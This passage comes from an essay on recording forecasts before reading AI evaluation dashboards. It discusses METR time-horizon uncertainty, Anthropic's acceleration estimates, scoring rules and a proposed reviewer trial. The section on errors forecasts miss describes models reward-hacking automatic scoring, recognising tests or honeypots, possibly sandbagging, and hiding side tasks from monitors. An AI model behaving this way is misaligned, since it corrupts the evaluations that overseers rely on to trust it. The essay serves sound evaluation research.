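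The fit depends on about 230 tasks in 80 families of similar tasks. To calculate an interval, METR repeatedly draws a random sample of families, then of tasks within them, then of attempts, and refits the curve each time. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The note's author had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Comparisons between models are a little more precise because they all face the same tasks, but the author still advises against caring whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

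A later METR (2026) analysis of the chart's assumptions found that removing the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the total, cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most other models' results changed by only 5% to 10%. Opus 4.6 had done far better than Opus 4.5 on a few public tasks about optimising machine learning code, going from 0% to 100% on one of them. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. The analyst suspected that the drop was just noise from a few tasks having so much influence on the results.

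The choice of curve also matters. When the analyst changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the altered results were strictly better. The curve no longer had to fit failures on easy tasks, so it fell more steeply and crossed 50% earlier. Other reasonable curves gave 50% horizons for Opus 4.6 that differed by a factor of about 1.5. Most of these results stayed within the published interval, partly because it is wide.

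The published intervals leave out errors in the human times. The analyst estimated that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. The tasks listed as longest probably rank that high partly because someone overestimated their length, which would inflate the horizons of the strongest models. Correcting for this might lower those horizons by about 30%, though the analyst could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

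By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

### Reading the trend

The newest models determine whether the line on the chart is bending upwards, and their time horizons are the least certain. METR also skips some models because it has limited staff. It lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a measurement, and warns readers not to treat the chart as a complete record.

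*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reanalyses the data by fitting four trends, including steady exponential growth and growth that speeds up. All four fitted equally well but gave different forecasts. The horizon would reach 125 years between June 2031 and October 2033 with steady growth, or between July 2028 and March 2032 with one kind of accelerating growth.

The acceleration may still be real. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared candidate curves by how well they predicted held-out data. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability metrics, which Epoch AI attributed to reasoning models. A reader who wants to know whether progress has sped up should look at several measures, because the newest point on METR's chart isn't enough to tell.

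A recorded forecast could make that dot less startling. Suppose that after Opus 4.5's result in December 2025, a reviewer expected the horizon to keep doubling every seven months. By late February, when METR added Opus 4.6, the forecast would have been about 6 hours. METR's corrected figure was 12. If the forecast and the measurement could each easily be off by a factor of two, the combined estimate is their midpoint on a logarithmic axis, about 8.5 hours. (METR had also moved to a larger set of tasks, so the two models' figures are only roughly comparable.)

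But many misreadings of METR's chart have nothing to do with chance. Coast FM's news story *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (February 2026) reported METR as finding that AI gets "twice as good" roughly every seven months. The length of the tasks AI can do doubles in that time, but that doesn't make AI twice as good in general. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how people repost the chart to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers.

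METR corrects several of these misreadings on its page. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work by itself, and models usually finish much faster. It applies mainly to software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The human times are closer to what a new hire would need than someone familiar with the project. A reviewer who correctly predicts an 8-hour horizon can still misread it in all of these ways.

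### Pressure to report

Retesting a strange result takes time. METR needs about 1,000 runs to measure one model's time horizon. In theory the runs take a day, but METR says the whole process takes at least one to two weeks because software breaks, tasks need fixing, and people have to check whether the model cheated.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, Fable 5.1 on September 1 and Fable 5.2 on November 9. Only ten weeks separated the last two releases, and training, testing and writing the system card all take up some of that time. An evaluator who finds an odd result in a subgroup shortly before a release can delay the release, leave the finding out, or report it without retesting.

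Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 two days after the June release. Several charts had the wrong model name, and one passage gave the wrong effort setting for the model's best result on a benchmark. These errors were small, and Anthropic listed them openly. But evaluators who don't have time to check chart labels probably don't have time to rerun every surprising subgroup either.

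Developers also have a reason to treat an apparent gain in coding as a finding, because it helps sell the model, and an apparent gain in weapons knowledge as noise, because it may require expensive safeguards. They have this incentive even when both results rest on the same number of questions. If a company wrote down forecasts for both kinds of test, outsiders could check for this bias by comparing how it handled the surprises.

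Results can be selectively displayed even when all of them are true. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) opens with examples that include three working electronic devices designed from scratch, two solved problems in the physics of black holes, and a formal version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem completed in 30 hours. Each success shows that the model can do such a thing at least once. To judge how often it succeeds, a reader would need to know how many similar projects the testers tried.

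Anthropic's system cards are less one-sided than its launch announcements. In the card for version 5.1, the company reported that the model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did, and that it showed slightly more misaligned behaviour overall than Claude Opus 5.

Outside evaluators also face pressures. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 assessing how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment but acknowledged that criticising Anthropic's redactions could affect its future access to companies. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

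### When the expectation is part of the evidence

METR's main estimate from that work was that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Other analyses of the data gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR said this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

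METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. When results are that ambiguous, the reader's prior strongly influences the conclusion, and outsiders can't check whether METR's was sound.

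The exact figure mattered because Anthropic had compared its research speedup with a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that Anthropic said in its public August risk report that AI was making research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

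METR was right about the wording, because the data can't distinguish 1.9 from 2. If we treat METR's later interval as a range of probable values, there is around a 40% chance that the true acceleration was above 2. The factor is also smaller if it counts only the acceleration AI caused. If AI caused 80% of a 1.9-fold acceleration, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

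On November 10, Anthropic stated in an amended S-1 (a filing that US companies make before selling shares to the public) that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. Anthropic's policy allows this because the threshold applies to either observed or expected acceleration. A day earlier, Anthropic had released Mythos 5.2. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic did not treat the model as triggering the corresponding category of risk in its system card. Mowshowitz objected to that decision, citing METR's estimate.

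Using expectations in this way is sensible for an early warning, because waiting for proof could leave too little time to prepare. But it makes a reviewer's recorded prediction harder to use. Normally, the reviewer can combine the prediction with the result because they come from separate sources. Here, the company's conclusion already includes a prediction, and the reviewer's own prediction may rest on the same trend.

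Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 50% chance that progress has doubled in speed. The reviewer then sees a trend in recent benchmark scores that is three times as likely if progress has doubled in speed as if it hasn't, which raises the chance to 75%. If the company then announces, based on the same trend, that it has met its threshold, the reviewer has learned nothing new and should stay at 75%. A reviewer who treats the announcement as new evidence of the same strength counts the trend twice and goes up to 90%.

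The announcement can still provide some new information if the company has private evidence, as Anthropic did. The reviewer has to work out how much of the conclusion came from that evidence and how much from a publicly visible trend, but the redactions make this nearly impossible for outsiders.

Staff surveys create a similar problem. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's survey of how staff used its models provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR criticised the number of respondents, the wording and the framing, and cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Employees who believe that AI is transforming their work may report a large speedup because they expect one. A reviewer who shares that belief and treats the survey as independent evidence counts the same belief twice.

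### How these reports differ from the chart experiments

The table compares the conditions of the 2023 scatterplot experiment with those of someone reading a capability report.

| Feature | Scatterplot experiment | Capability report | Likely effect on the benefit of predicting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Crowdworkers | Often specialists | Unclear |
| Number of charts | 16, one at a time | Dozens, in any order | Smaller, if forecasting takes time from reading |
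| Related results | Separate topics | Many tests of similar skills | Smaller |
| Real patterns | Half of the questions | Most scores improve | Smaller for "it improved", unclear for "it improved most here" |
| Truth and common belief | Matched by design | May conflict | Smaller, or harmful |
| Stakes | No decision depended on the answers | Release, security and sales | Depends on the cost of a missed danger |

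Expertise could make recording predictions more or less useful. Specialists know more about what a new training method is likely to change, so their forecasts may be more informative. But they may also already be wary of small samples, so recording a forecast may prevent fewer mistakes. Expertise did not clearly help the virologists who forecast Active Site's laboratory trial or the participants in Zgraggen's study who had a background in statistics.

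Overlap between benchmarks makes forecasts seem better than they are. Suppose a reviewer predicts that all eight software benchmarks will improve by more than average, and they do. If the correlation between their gains is 0.8, the eight results contain about as much information about general software ability as 1.2 unrelated results would. The reviewer has made roughly one correct prediction, but someone looking at eight green bars on a dashboard might count eight.

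The biggest difference is that the experimenters made the crowd's beliefs true, whereas common beliefs about AI can be wrong. Respondents to AI Digest's survey mistakenly doubted that OpenAI would raise its risk rating in 2025, and a reviewer who shared their doubt would have been inclined to dismiss early evidence of the change. Dismissing such evidence in a safety report could do far more harm than a false alarm, whereas missing a pattern in the experiment had no consequences.

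These differences mostly suggest that the 12% reduction would be smaller for AI reviewers, but their access to better information favours a larger one. The experiment's participants had only everyday intuition about topics such as income and free time, while an AI reviewer can consult earlier models' scores, the training changes and past forecasting errors. Forecasts based on this information could be much better than a crowdworker's guesses, though nobody has measured whether they change what reviewers report.

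### Errors that no forecast corrects

All the calculations so far assume that the test measures the right thing and that chance is the only source of error. If some test questions leaked into the training data and raised the geometry score by 10 points, adding more questions of the same kind would not remove that error. With 20 questions, leakage and chance together would produce a typical error of about 15 points. With 2,000 questions, the chance error would almost vanish, but the 10 points from leakage would remain. A correctly weighted average of the forecast and the score would then give the forecast very little weight, so the forecast would do little to correct the error.

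A forecast can even make a leak harder to notice. For example, a reviewer who expected 70% may not be suspicious of a score of 70%, even if the true accuracy is 60% and a leak raised the score. Evaluators can check for leaks whatever the score by comparing results on public and private questions, as METR did for Opus 4.6.

Weak prompting causes the opposite error by making a model seem less capable than it is. Before the real test, METR tries each model on a small set of practice tasks to choose suitable software tools and fix avoidable failures. It also checks whether the model had enough tokens, the units of text that models process. In Anthropic's exercise with Mythos 5.2, teams reported significant trouble with the product and its tools, which was not necessarily the model's fault. A reviewer who predicted a low score would see a low score as confirmation, although a better setup might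 have produced a much higher one.

Cheating can also raise a score. METR searches its runs for "reward hacks", in which a model passes the automatic scoring without doing the task as intended, and several people review the suspicious runs. A reviewer who predicted that the model would pass cannot tell from the chart how it passed.

Finally, models may behave differently when they recognise a test. In a November 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, Girit, Hariharan and Shor describe using AI agents to explore 19 alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves well, and 36 capability evaluations. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two apart. They often noticed that an environment looked fake or that a task was a honeypot, a trap that tempts the model to misbehave.

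If a model behaves well only because it has recognised that it is being tested, repeating the test gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. The same is true if a model deliberately does badly on tests of dangerous skills (sandbagging). Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no sandbagging, but the company reported that the model was among its most capable at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks undetected. Anthropic took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. A reviewer who predicted good behaviour and saw it would have no surprising result to investigate.

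## A procedure for reviewers and a trial that would test it

Nobody has tested a complete routine for using forecasts to read AI evaluation results. The routine proposed here combines the parts with the best evidence or the soundest logic behind them. It assumes a dashboard that compares a new model with its predecessor on 40 subgroups.

1. Someone other than the reviewer prepares blank charts with each subgroup's name, number of questions and old score. Every axis runs from 0 to 100%. The blank charts that Koonchanok and colleagues used in PredictMe also marked the range of the data, but a reviewer who sees an axis stop at 75% can guess that no score was higher.
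2. For each subgroup, the reviewer writes down the accuracy they expect and a range that they think has an 80% chance of containing the true value. They mark any forecast that is only a guess. Several PredictMe users said they were unsure of their predictions, and the researchers suggest recording confidence for that reason.
3. The reviewer names the findings they would report, with a direction, such as "geometry will improve by more than the average gain". If some score would make them raise a warning, they write that down too.
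4. The reviewer saves the forecasts in a system that adds a time stamp, blocks later changes and logs when they first open the results.
5. The dashboard displays the forecast, the result and its sampling error side by side, in the same units, with a line at the average gain.
6. If a result is surprising, evaluators run both versions on fresh questions before anyone describes it as a finding. Until then, the report can list it only as unconfirmed. A possible danger goes to the people who handle warnings straight away.

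For the geometry questions, "50%, give or take 10" becomes an 80% range of 37% to 63% for the true accuracy. Sampling error widens the range for a score on 20 questions to about 31% to 69%, and the actual score of 70% is just outside it. Suppose the new version then gets 55 of 100 fresh questions right. Its true accuracy is probably between 45% and 64%, so the first score was at least partly luck. The old version has to answer the fresh questions too, in case they are easier. Evaluators should also judge the second result on its own, because they chose geometry for its high first score, and averaging the two scores would include some of the luck from the first.

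Even well-calibrated 80% ranges miss a fifth of the time, so this dashboard would produce about 8 surprises. Evaluators can save effort by retesting only those the report would mention. A correct prediction also isn't enough to make a result a finding. If the reviewer predicted that geometry would beat the average gain, but the interval for the difference includes zero, the report shouldn't single geometry out.

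### The cost in time

At the PredictMe users' pace of about 40 seconds per prediction, predicting 40 subgroups would take 26 minutes and predicting 200 would take over two hours. Reviewers would probably be slower, because they also have to give a range and name findings. On a deadline, they might also look at the data less, as PredictMe users did.

It makes more sense to write separate forecasts only for the subgroups that matter for a decision, such as those that could trigger a safeguard or appear in the report's summary. The reviewer has to choose these before seeing any results. Forecasting eight would take five or ten minutes, and a single forecast can cover the remaining 32, for example "a gain of 5 points in each, give or take 8". Those 32 stay on the dashboard, and the reviewer can still retest any that show a striking result.

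### Forecasts written to mislead

Suppose a company tests its model on how to make a biological weapon. The staff expect a score of 50%, but they record a prediction of 70% so that a high score will look expected. If the model then scores 70%, the procedure doesn't flag it. They could also avoid a flag by predicting a range so wide that no score would fall outside it. Someone who wants a product to look impressive has the opposite incentive, which is to predict a low score so that the improvement looks surprising.

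Independent forecasters, like those in Chan's proposal for GovAI, make this harder. If the company forecasts 70% and the outsiders forecast 50%, the company has to explain the gap before anyone knows the result. Chan would also stop the company from running the tests before it forecasts, if necessary by having staff make their forecasts in a monitored room. A company that runs the tests itself could also cheat by altering the results to match its forecasts.

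The warning threshold from step 3 should not depend on the forecast. If a score of 70% warrants a warning, it does so even when the company expected that score.

A checker can also detect consistent exaggeration, because about half of the results should fall below honest forecasts. With 20 unrelated honest forecasts, there is only about a 2% chance that 15 or more results would fall below them. But subgroup results tend to rise and fall together, so the checker needs forecasts for several model releases rather than for 20 bars on one dashboard.

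### Scoring a range

A scoring rule can make vague or inflated ranges costly. One common rule, the interval score, charges the forecaster for the width of the range and adds a penalty if the result falls outside it. For an 80% range from l to u and a result y, the score is

(u − l) + 10 × (the distance from y to the nearest end of the range, if y is outside it).

Lower scores are better, and the 10 means that forecasters get their best expected score by giving their honest 80% range. Raising the upper end by one point always adds one point to the score, but it also removes 10 points whenever the result is higher still. Raising it therefore improves the expected score only while the chance of a higher result is above 10%. The same logic applies to the lower end, so the best range leaves out a 10% chance on each side.

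Since nobody knows the model's true accuracy, the rule has to use the dashboard score, and software should first widen the reviewer's range to allow for sampling error. Lower scores are better. The geometry reviewer's range of 31% to 69% is 38 points wide, and a result of 70% is one point outside it, so the reviewer scores 38 + 10 = 48. A reviewer who had claimed to be within 5 points would have a widened range of 34% to 66% and would score 32 + 40 = 72. If the result had been 55%, the narrower range would have scored better, with 32 against 38. Writing "0 to 100%" always scores 100.

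Someone who believes "50%, give or take 10" and writes that down has an expected score of about 53, where lower is better. Writing 70% instead doubles it to about 107. But moving the whole range up by 5 points adds only about 3, so the rule does little to discourage small exaggerations. No score will matter much to a company if an honest forecast could delay a valuable release, which is a good reason to use forecasters with nothing at stake.

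Explaining the rule in detail may also backfire. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, studied a popular rule for eliciting the probability of an event. Students knew the chance that a computer had picked a red urn rather than a blue one, and only had to report it. An honest report gave them the best odds of winning $8. All of them read that honesty was best, but only some saw exactly how each answer would affect their odds.

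Students who saw the numbers gave a false answer 41.5% of the time, compared with 21.7% for those who did not. The false answers also tended to move towards 50%. The payoffs may explain this. If the true chance of red was 80%, an honest student would win 84% of the time. Reporting 70% lowered this only to 83%, but raised the chance of winning if the urn was blue from 36% to 51%. Many students seem to have accepted a slightly lower overall chance of winning in return for a better chance if the urn was blue. In another group, which learned the payoffs gradually from feedback, false answers rose from about 22% in the first two rounds to 34% in the last two.

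The distortion was large enough to change a study's conclusion. When Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on gender and competition, men were more overconfident than women only when participants had not seen the payoff numbers. A later review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024), concluded that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage truthful answers.

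Reviewers differ from students playing for $8, and the interval score works differently from the rule in the experiment, but both rules penalize small departures from honesty very lightly. It seems safest to tell reviewers that an honest range scores best and to provide the formula on request. In the group that wasn't shown the numbers, only one student in 60 asked for them. Reviewers still need feedback, but it can cover their accuracy, such as "your 80% ranges contained 62% of the results", rather than their points.

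### Other ways to prevent false discoveries

Some simpler remedies don't depend on anyone's forecast being good. The table compares them with recorded predictions.

| Remedy | What it mainly prevents | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded prediction | Changing one's expectations to fit the result | Shared false beliefs, and faulty scores that look as expected |
| Error bars | Treating a noisy score as exact | False alarms from looking at many bars |
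| Multiple-comparison correction | False alarms from looking at many bars | More missed discoveries |
| Lineup | Seeing a pattern in random variation | Uncertainty about what "random" should mean |
| Fresh questions | Reporting a lucky draw | Faults that the new questions share, such as a biased grader |

A lineup hides the real chart among simulated ones. *Statistical inference for exploratory data analysis and model diagnostics* (Buja, Cook and colleagues, 2009) developed the idea for people who explore data without a fixed hypothesis. To make a lineup for the dashboard, software could create 19 simulated dashboards, each by shuffling the questions among the subgroups while keeping each subgroup the same size. Any subgroup that stands out on those 19 does so by chance. Someone who has not seen the real dashboard then picks the most striking of the 20. If no subgroup really differs from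 the rest, they will pick the real one 5% of the time.

A lineup lets the viewer respond to any feature of the chart and explain afterwards what it was, whereas step 3 of the procedure requires findings to be named in advance. The simulated charts show how often chance produces something equally striking. Buja and colleagues also worry that strict plans can stop analysts from noticing structure they never thought to look for. A reviewer who studies only the named subgroups runs that risk.

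Lineups take more work than a calculation, though. Li, Cook and colleagues (2023), in *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests*, advise against using one where an adequate conventional test exists. Such a test exists for a single difference in scores, so lineups are more useful for scaling plots and for the overall look of a dashboard. Li and colleagues also point out that with large samples, conventional tests can flag differences too small to matter, which a person looking at a lineup may rightly ignore.

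The result also depends on what the software simulates. *To design interfaces for exploratory data analysis, we need theories* (2021) cautions that some choices are obviously false, and that having to choose adds another decision for the analyst. If the software simulated a model that had not improved at anything, viewers would easily spot the real dashboard of a model that had improved at everything, but they would learn nothing about geometry in particular. Shuffling the questions among subgroups avoids this because it keeps the average gain.

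Buja and colleagues also suggest a quicker exercise, which they call the Rorschach after the inkblot test. The viewer looks through simulated charts before seeing the real one, to get used to the patterns that chance can produce. A reviewer could do this in a minute or two while the results load.

Error bars and lineups share the principle that "statistical significance should imply visual distinction" (*Colour Blinded by the Noise*, 2026). The paper objects to charts that colour real data differently from simulated data, because the colour makes them look different whatever the numbers are. Step 5 could cause the same problem. A blue forecast at 50% and an orange result at 60% look different, even if 20 questions are too few to distinguish them. The dashboard should therefore make the overlap between their ranges more prominent than the gap between their midpoints.

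Retesting on fresh questions is probably the strongest of these remedies. In the earlier example with 4 real changes among 40 subgroups, the first pass produces 2 true findings and 1.8 false ones on average. If evaluators retest these with enough new questions to detect 90% of real changes, they keep 1.8 true findings and 0.09 false ones, so the false share falls from 47% to 5%. If the first pass used 20 questions per subgroup, each retest needs about 55, or roughly 210 in total. But somebody has to write good new questions of the same kind and keep them out of training data.

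A team can combine all of these, but forecasts must come first and lineups second, because both need someone who has not seen the results. The full display with error bars comes next, and the retests last. Corrections for multiple comparisons help the team decide what to retest. A team that can use only two remedies should choose error bars and retests on fresh questions, since both work even when everyone's expectations are wrong. Nobody knows how much a forecast adds for a reviewer who already has those two.

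### A trial with known answers

A good trial needs experienced reviewers, realistic dashboards and true results that the experimenters know. They can get these results from benchmarks that two models have already answered in full. If a subgroup has 1,000 questions, they can calculate exactly how much the newer model gained on those questions, then show the reviewer a random 20. Kawano and colleagues did the same to compare statistical methods. Experimenters can reuse the stored answers without running the models again, so they can give each reviewer a different random draw and keep one unlucky sample from misleading the whole group.

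Some subgroups in the trial should have 200 questions instead of 20. In the 2023 experiment, people who predicted first were too suspicious of large samples. The trial should check whether professionals make the same mistake.

Each reviewer would read a short briefing that gives the old scores and accurately describes how the developers trained the new model. The briefing would omit model names because reviewers may remember published results. A separate panel of experts would read the same briefing and forecast which subgroups will improve by clearly more than the average. The experimenters would then choose subgroups so that the panel's forecast is wrong for half of those with a real pattern and half of those without one, which gives four kinds of subgroup.

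| | Experts expected it to stand out | Experts did not expect it to stand out |
|---|---|---|
| It really stands out | Predicting should help reviewers find it | Predicting may lead reviewers to dismiss it |
| It does not stand out | Predicting may make noise more convincing | Predicting should protect against noise |

This design would distinguish between the two explanations that the 2023 experiment could not. If predicting makes people read charts better, the prediction group should do better in all four cells. If predicting only makes people rely on intuition, the group should do better where the experts were right and worse where the experts were wrong.

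Few real subgroups will have gained exactly the average. The experimenters could count a subgroup as standing out if its gain on the full set is at least 10 points above the average, and as not standing out if its gain is within 3 points of the average. They would leave out the subgroups in between.

A computer would randomly assign reviewers to predict first or not. Both groups should see the same blank charts and question counts, and both should have error bars in the results. Otherwise, readers might attribute to predictions a benefit that error bars alone could provide. Both groups should also have the same total time, so that time spent predicting leaves less time for the results. Reviewers would be free to open any subgroup and would write up whatever they considered a finding, as they do at work.

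People who don't know which group each report came from would compare its findings with the full results. They would count the false findings and the real patterns the reviewer missed. Before the trial starts, the experimenters should decide how bad a miss is compared with a false finding. If they consider a miss three times as bad, predicting first is worthwhile only if it prevents more than three false findings for each extra miss it causes.

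### How many reviewers it would take

Suppose the experimenters want an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the false discovery rate from 53.5% to 47.2%, the difference that Koonchanok and colleagues found, using the usual 5% significance threshold. If p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, the number of reported findings they need in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

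The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of success. Substituting the rates gives 7.85 × 0.498 / 0.00397, or about 985 findings per group. If the 2023 experiment had about 450 per group, it had slightly less than a 50% chance of detecting an effect of the size it reported, even if all the answers were independent.

Findings from the same reviewer would not be independent, because some reviewers are more careful than others. If each reviewer reports m findings, and the correlation between two findings from the same reviewer is ρ, the experimenters have to multiply the required number of findings by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 10 findings each and a correlation of 0.1, they would need 1.9 times as many findings, or about 1,870 per group. The table converts this into the number of reviewers needed.

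| Correlation within a reviewer | Reviewers per group, 5 findings each | Reviewers per group, 10 findings each | Reviewers per group, 20 findings each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 197 | 99 | 50 |
| 0.05 | 237 | 143 | 97 |
| 0.1 | 276 | 188 | 143 |
| 0.2 | 355 | 276 | 237 |

Each additional dashboard per reviewer helps less than the one before. With a correlation of 0.1, the trial still needs about 99 reviewers per group, however many findings each one reports. Having everyone first read a practice dashboard without predicting would help adjust for differences between reviewers. If their results on it had a correlation of 0.5 with their later results, the trial could use about a quarter fewer reviewers.

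Experienced reviewers may also make fewer false discoveries than crowdworkers, which would make an improvement harder to detect. If their rate is 30% and predicting reduces it by the same 12%, to 26.4%, the trial needs about 2,450 findings per group before adjusting for correlation.

Few organisations could recruit several hundred professional reviewers of AI evaluations, so several companies and government institutes would probably have to run the trial together. A smaller trial could still detect a large effect. With 33 reviewers per group, 10 findings each and a correlation of 0.1 between findings from the same reviewer, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 53.5% to 38.5%. A non-significant result would not rule out a benefit as large as the one in the scatterplot experiment.
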